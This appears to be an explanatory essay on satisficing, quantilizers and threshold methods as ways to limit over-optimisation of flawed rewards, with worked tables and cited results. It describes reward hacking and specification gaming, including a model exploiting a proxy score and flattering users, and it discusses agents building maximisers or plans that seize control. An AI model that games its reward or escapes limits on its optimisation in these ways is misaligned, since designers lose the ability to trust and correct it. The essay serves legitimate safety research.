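An assistant that learns its user's goals from her choices and answers will get some of them wrong, and so will a designer who writes the goals down by hand. Simon's reason for satisficing was limited computing power, but these errors are a separate reason not to maximise. A machine with unlimited computing power could find the option with the highest stated utility, but that option may score highest because of an error in the stated utility. Bounded optimality does not solve this problem, since it takes the utility function as given.

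*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists examples of what AI researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximised its score by circling round a single boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures meant to evolve fast walking grew large legs and fell over, because falling counted as speed.

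### How a useful score becomes misleading

A flawed score can be reliable for ordinary options but not for the highest-scoring ones. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives one of three answers to a question, and one of the three is rare. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature that is strong in the rare answer.

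| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward ranks the two common answers correctly, so a developer who checked a few typical answers would probably trust it. But a maximiser would always give the rare answer, which is the worst of the three.

Developers often use a milder form of optimisation called best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This method selects the rare answer whenever it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

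| Answers written | Chance of keeping the rare answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

A little selection helps because it removes mediocre answers. Acceptability falls when there are more than four answers to choose from, and with 20 it is lower than with no selection. The reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the reward will not notice this decline, which is known as over-optimisation.

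*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold-standard" reward model to supply the labels instead, and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. Larger language models gave better answers overall, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones.

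How far to optimise depends on how much data went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They found that the improvement over the original model grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}$$

Here *M* is the number of comparisons, and *K* measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point, as the information term does in Ortega and colleagues' formula. The square root arises because the best of *n* draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the average, and picking it adds at most ln *n* to *K*.

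The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%, since ln *M* doubles and √2 is about 1.41. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing *K* in step with ln *M*, because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In both sets of experiments the "true" reward was a model's score, so the exact curves may differ when people judge.

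### Three designs that do not maximise

A threshold agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level. Simon left this rule, among others, out of his 1955 paper.

The essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that values paperclips and has a threshold of nine. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. By contrast, a maximiser whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would make no more than it needed, but it might count them repeatedly to become slightly more certain that it had nine.

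Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designer supplies a distribution γ of ordinary plans, for example plans weighted by how likely a person would be to carry them out. The quantilizer ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. Apart from ties at the cut-off, it chooses plan *a* with probability

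$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With *q* = 1 it reproduces ordinary behaviour, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the plans that γ allows.

A target-range agent tries to bring the expected total of one or more measures into a range that the user has set. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. If *o*, *a* and *c* are the numbers of oranges and apples and the total cost in euros, the agent has to ensure that

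$$o + a = 10, \qquad c \le 10$$

Buying eleven pieces of fruit fails just as buying nine does. The agent never combines the measures into a single score.

Suppose there is one measure, the target is between 5 and 6, and two actions lead to average totals of 3 and 9. Neither action meets the target, but choosing randomly between them can meet it on average. The agent first provisionally picks an action by any method, say the one with an average total of 9. It then adds an action from the other side of the target and gives its original pick as much probability as the target allows. In this example, that probability is one half, since 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6. After acting, the agent calculates a new target for the remaining steps and repeats the process.

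Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total falls within the range whenever that is possible, provided that the agent has a correct model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs. The agent could use its freedom in the provisional pick to be cautious, for example by preferring actions close to a default policy or by avoiding situations from which it could throw its surroundings into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these safety measures too, because they may also contain errors, and suggest Boltzmann choice instead.

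### One harmful plan in a thousand

Suppose 1,000 plans are equally likely under ordinary behaviour, and one of them is harmful but scores highest. A maximiser always takes the harmful plan. A 10% quantilizer picks at random from the top 100 plans, so on average it takes the harmful one once in 100 decisions, compared with once in 1,000 under ordinary behaviour.

The quantilizer is thus ten times as likely to cause harm as ordinary behaviour, and this is the most that a 10% quantilizer can ever be. By definition, it never chooses a plan with more than 1/*q* times the plan's ordinary probability. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does and the stated utility leaves out, with *c*(*a*) never negative. Multiplying each plan's probability by its harm and adding up gives

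$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The designer doesn't need to know which plans are harmful or why. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

The bound limits harm only relative to ordinary behaviour. Suppose the 1,000 plans have scores from 1 to 1,000, and the scores are accurate except that the top plan also does harm that its score doesn't reflect.

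| Agent | Average stated score | True average if the harm is 10,000 | True average if the harm is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour | 500.5 | 490.5 | −499.5 |
| 10% quantilizer | 950.5 | 850.5 | −9,049.5 |
| 1% quantilizer | 995.5 | −4.5 | −99,004.5 |
| Maximiser | 1,000 | −9,000 | −999,000 |

If the harm is 10,000, the 10% quantilizer is much better than either extreme, and the best value of *q* is about 14%. If the harm is 1,000,000, imitating ordinary behaviour is the best of these policies, but doing nothing would be better still. A quantilizer is therefore a reasonable design only when ordinary plans are very unlikely to be disastrous. To choose *q* well, the designer needs a rough idea of how much harm the stated utility might be missing.

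### When the guarantee fails

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The risks accumulate even if each decision is separate. Over 100 decisions of the kind above, the 10% quantilizer has a 63% chance of taking the harmful plan at least once, compared with 10% for ordinary behaviour. The increase in risk is larger when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose the harm occurs only if an agent picks the top plan three times in a row. Ordinary behaviour would lead to this once in a billion attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each choice separately would do it once in a million, which is 1,000 times as often. Quantilizing whole sequences of three plans would limit the increase to a factor of ten again, but the agent would have to rank a billion sequences.

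Taylor's guarantee also assumes that the stated utility errs only by being too generous. Carey extends it to cases where plans may have unstated benefits of up to *c*. If ordinary behaviour loses at most *k* on average from everything the stated utility omits, the quantilizer's true average is at least

$$E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

In the table's second column of results, *k* is 10 and *c* is 0, so a 10% quantilizer is guaranteed 950.5 − 100 = 850.5, which is exactly what it gets. If other plans might have unstated benefits of up to 20, the guarantee falls by 180, because those benefits could offset a much larger harm in the ordinary average.

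Carey also proves that quantilizing is not always the best compromise. If the stated utility can miss only a limited amount of harm but any amount of benefit, either maximising or imitation gives the best guarantee. For instance, if a score of 1,000 can be too high by at most 40, a maximiser that reaches it is guaranteed at least 960. If errors in both directions are unlimited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

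Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scores, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each.

| Task | Flawed score | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Forward lean | Leaned over and fell |
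| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers had higher true scores than the maximisers on all three tasks. The 1% quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so it was a poor predictor of where the method would help. One likely reason is that the programs only approximated the top demonstrations, and had fewer to learn from when *q* was small.

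### Extreme plans and hidden maximisers

A threshold does not exclude extreme plans. In the example of 1,000 plans, a threshold of 901 allows the harmful plan and 99 others, and the definition doesn't determine which one the agent chooses. If the agent draws ordinary plans at random until one reaches the threshold, it behaves exactly like a 10% quantilizer. If it uses a powerful search that starts with the highest-scoring plans, it behaves like a maximiser. A threshold agent's safety therefore depends on how it searches.

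A target range can exclude a plan for scoring too high, but not a harmful plan that scores within the range. Dima and colleagues' agent may even pick a plan above the range if a counteracting plan brings the average back down. An agent asked for ten cups of tea also meets its target on average if it is equally likely to make none or twenty, so Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions with less variable results.

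*Satisficers want to become maximisers* raises the further objection that an agent that can rewrite its own program or build another agent may reach its threshold by creating a maximiser, since a maximiser of the same utility should do at least as well as any other design. All the dangers of maximising would then return. The argument shows only that a threshold agent may create a maximiser. If an agent wants nine paperclips and has a working paperclip machine, running the machine is easier. The danger is greater when the threshold is so high that few simple plans can reach it.

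MIRI argues that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If one in a million ordinary plans would give a maximiser control, a 10% quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan in each decision. How well this protects against maximisers depends on which plans the designer counts as ordinary. Engineers write optimisation programs every day, so a quantilizer that imitates engineers might build maximisers fairly often. A target-range agent has some reason not to build a maximiser of the measure it is meant to keep in range, because that maximiser would overshoot, but it could still build one that maximises the chance of landing inside the range.

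### What limited optimisation gives up

The limit that protects against rare harmful plans applies equally to rare good ones. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a 10% quantilizer finds the cure at most once in 100,000 attempts. In the table of 1,000 plans, the quantilizer lost only about 5% of the stated score because good plans were common.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer that takes its ordinary plans from a generative model, such as a language model, is more dangerous than that model to the extent that it is more powerful. The method would therefore gain little safety for a given level of performance. It also takes a lot of computing, since finding one plan in the top 1% requires generating about 100 on average. This criticism is fair for very small values of *q*, but power and danger need not rise at the same rate. In the table,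 going from ordinary behaviour to the 10% quantilizer nearly doubled the average score and increased expected harm slightly. Going from there to a maximiser added little to the score but a great deal to the harm.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a theoretical case for an intermediate amount of optimisation. It studies agents that maximise a fixed objective about outcomes, and proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount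 avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

The proof assumes that nearly all possible outcomes are much worse than the present, so an agent aiming at the wrong one almost certainly makes things worse. This assumption is plausible for an agent that can reshape the world, but much less so for a program that sorts letters. The theorem also concerns a fixed objective, whereas designers often correct an objective when they see it going wrong. It supports limits on optimisation in general, but designers can't use it to decide where to set those limits.

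### Thresholds for language models

Best-of-*n* is already close to a quantilizer, because it never makes an answer more than *n* times as likely as before. In the example with three answers, a 10% quantilizer would give the rare answer 20% of the time and have an average acceptability of 0.80, almost the same as best-of-10. A developer must still decide when to stop optimizing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the true reward under best-of-*n* and two related methods has at most one peak, and offers an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find it. HedgeTune needs information about the true reward, so the developer would first have to obtain trusted ratings for some answers.

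Other methods set thresholds for some qualities and maximise another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) cites Simon as the inspiration for one such method, SITAlign. The method grew out of an experiment in which a model wrote 20 answers to each prompt and a reward model scored their harmlessness between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless, which suggested that a higher score was often unnecessary.

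SITAlign therefore maximises helpfulness while requiring the expected harmlessness score to reach a threshold. At each step it takes ten candidate next tokens, estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be, and adjusts the weight on harmlessness to meet the threshold. The main baseline, MOD, maximises a weighted sum of the two scores. GPT-4 compared both methods' answers with the original model's. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's, and about 10% higher in a similar test that set the threshold on humour.

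MOD did better on the qualities that SITAlign only held to a threshold, so SITAlign struck a different balance rather than improving on every measure. Its threshold was also modest, since its answers had to match or beat the original model's on harmlessness in only half of the comparisons. Because the requirement applies to an expected score, an individual answer can still be harmful.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) calculates the weight in advance from a small set of examples. Its method, LARA, scores each answer *y* by

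$$r(y) - \lambda\,c(y)$$

where *r* is helpfulness, *c* is a safety cost, and λ is a weight that keeps the average cost within its limit. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness of 8 and a cost of 3, and another has 6 and 1. With λ = 0.5 the first wins by 6.5 to 5.5, but with λ = 2 the second wins by 4 to 2. LARA worked best with best-of-*n*, where it beat the other methods that leave the model unchanged and came close to methods that retrain it.

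Unlike a threshold agent, these methods maximise a score once they have set λ, as the formula shows. They are useful when a designer finds it easier to state an acceptable level of risk than to say how much helpfulness a unit of risk is worth. But if the helpfulness model overrates some rare answer, or the safety model misses its danger, the method will still select for that answer. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds reduce over-optimisation.

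A developer can also correct the score for the answers that optimisation will lead to. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers an automated judge that is right about typical answers but overrates a few rare ones. Experts can correct it, but only for answers they see. Suppose a model has 100 different bad answers that the judge overrates, and gives each once in 100,000 attempts. Experts who check 70,000 random answers will still miss about half of the bad ones, and training against the judge will lead the model to those.

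Their method, envelope sampling, estimates how likely each answer could become if the developer trained the model on any plausible correction of the judge, and shows the experts more of the answers that could become common. In a simplified model with these 100 bad answers, about 1,540 expert labels are enough to find them all with 95% probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users, correcting the judge this way reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with the original model's typical answers did not. The method assumes that the judge is never too far from the experts' view, which a developer usually cannot verify.
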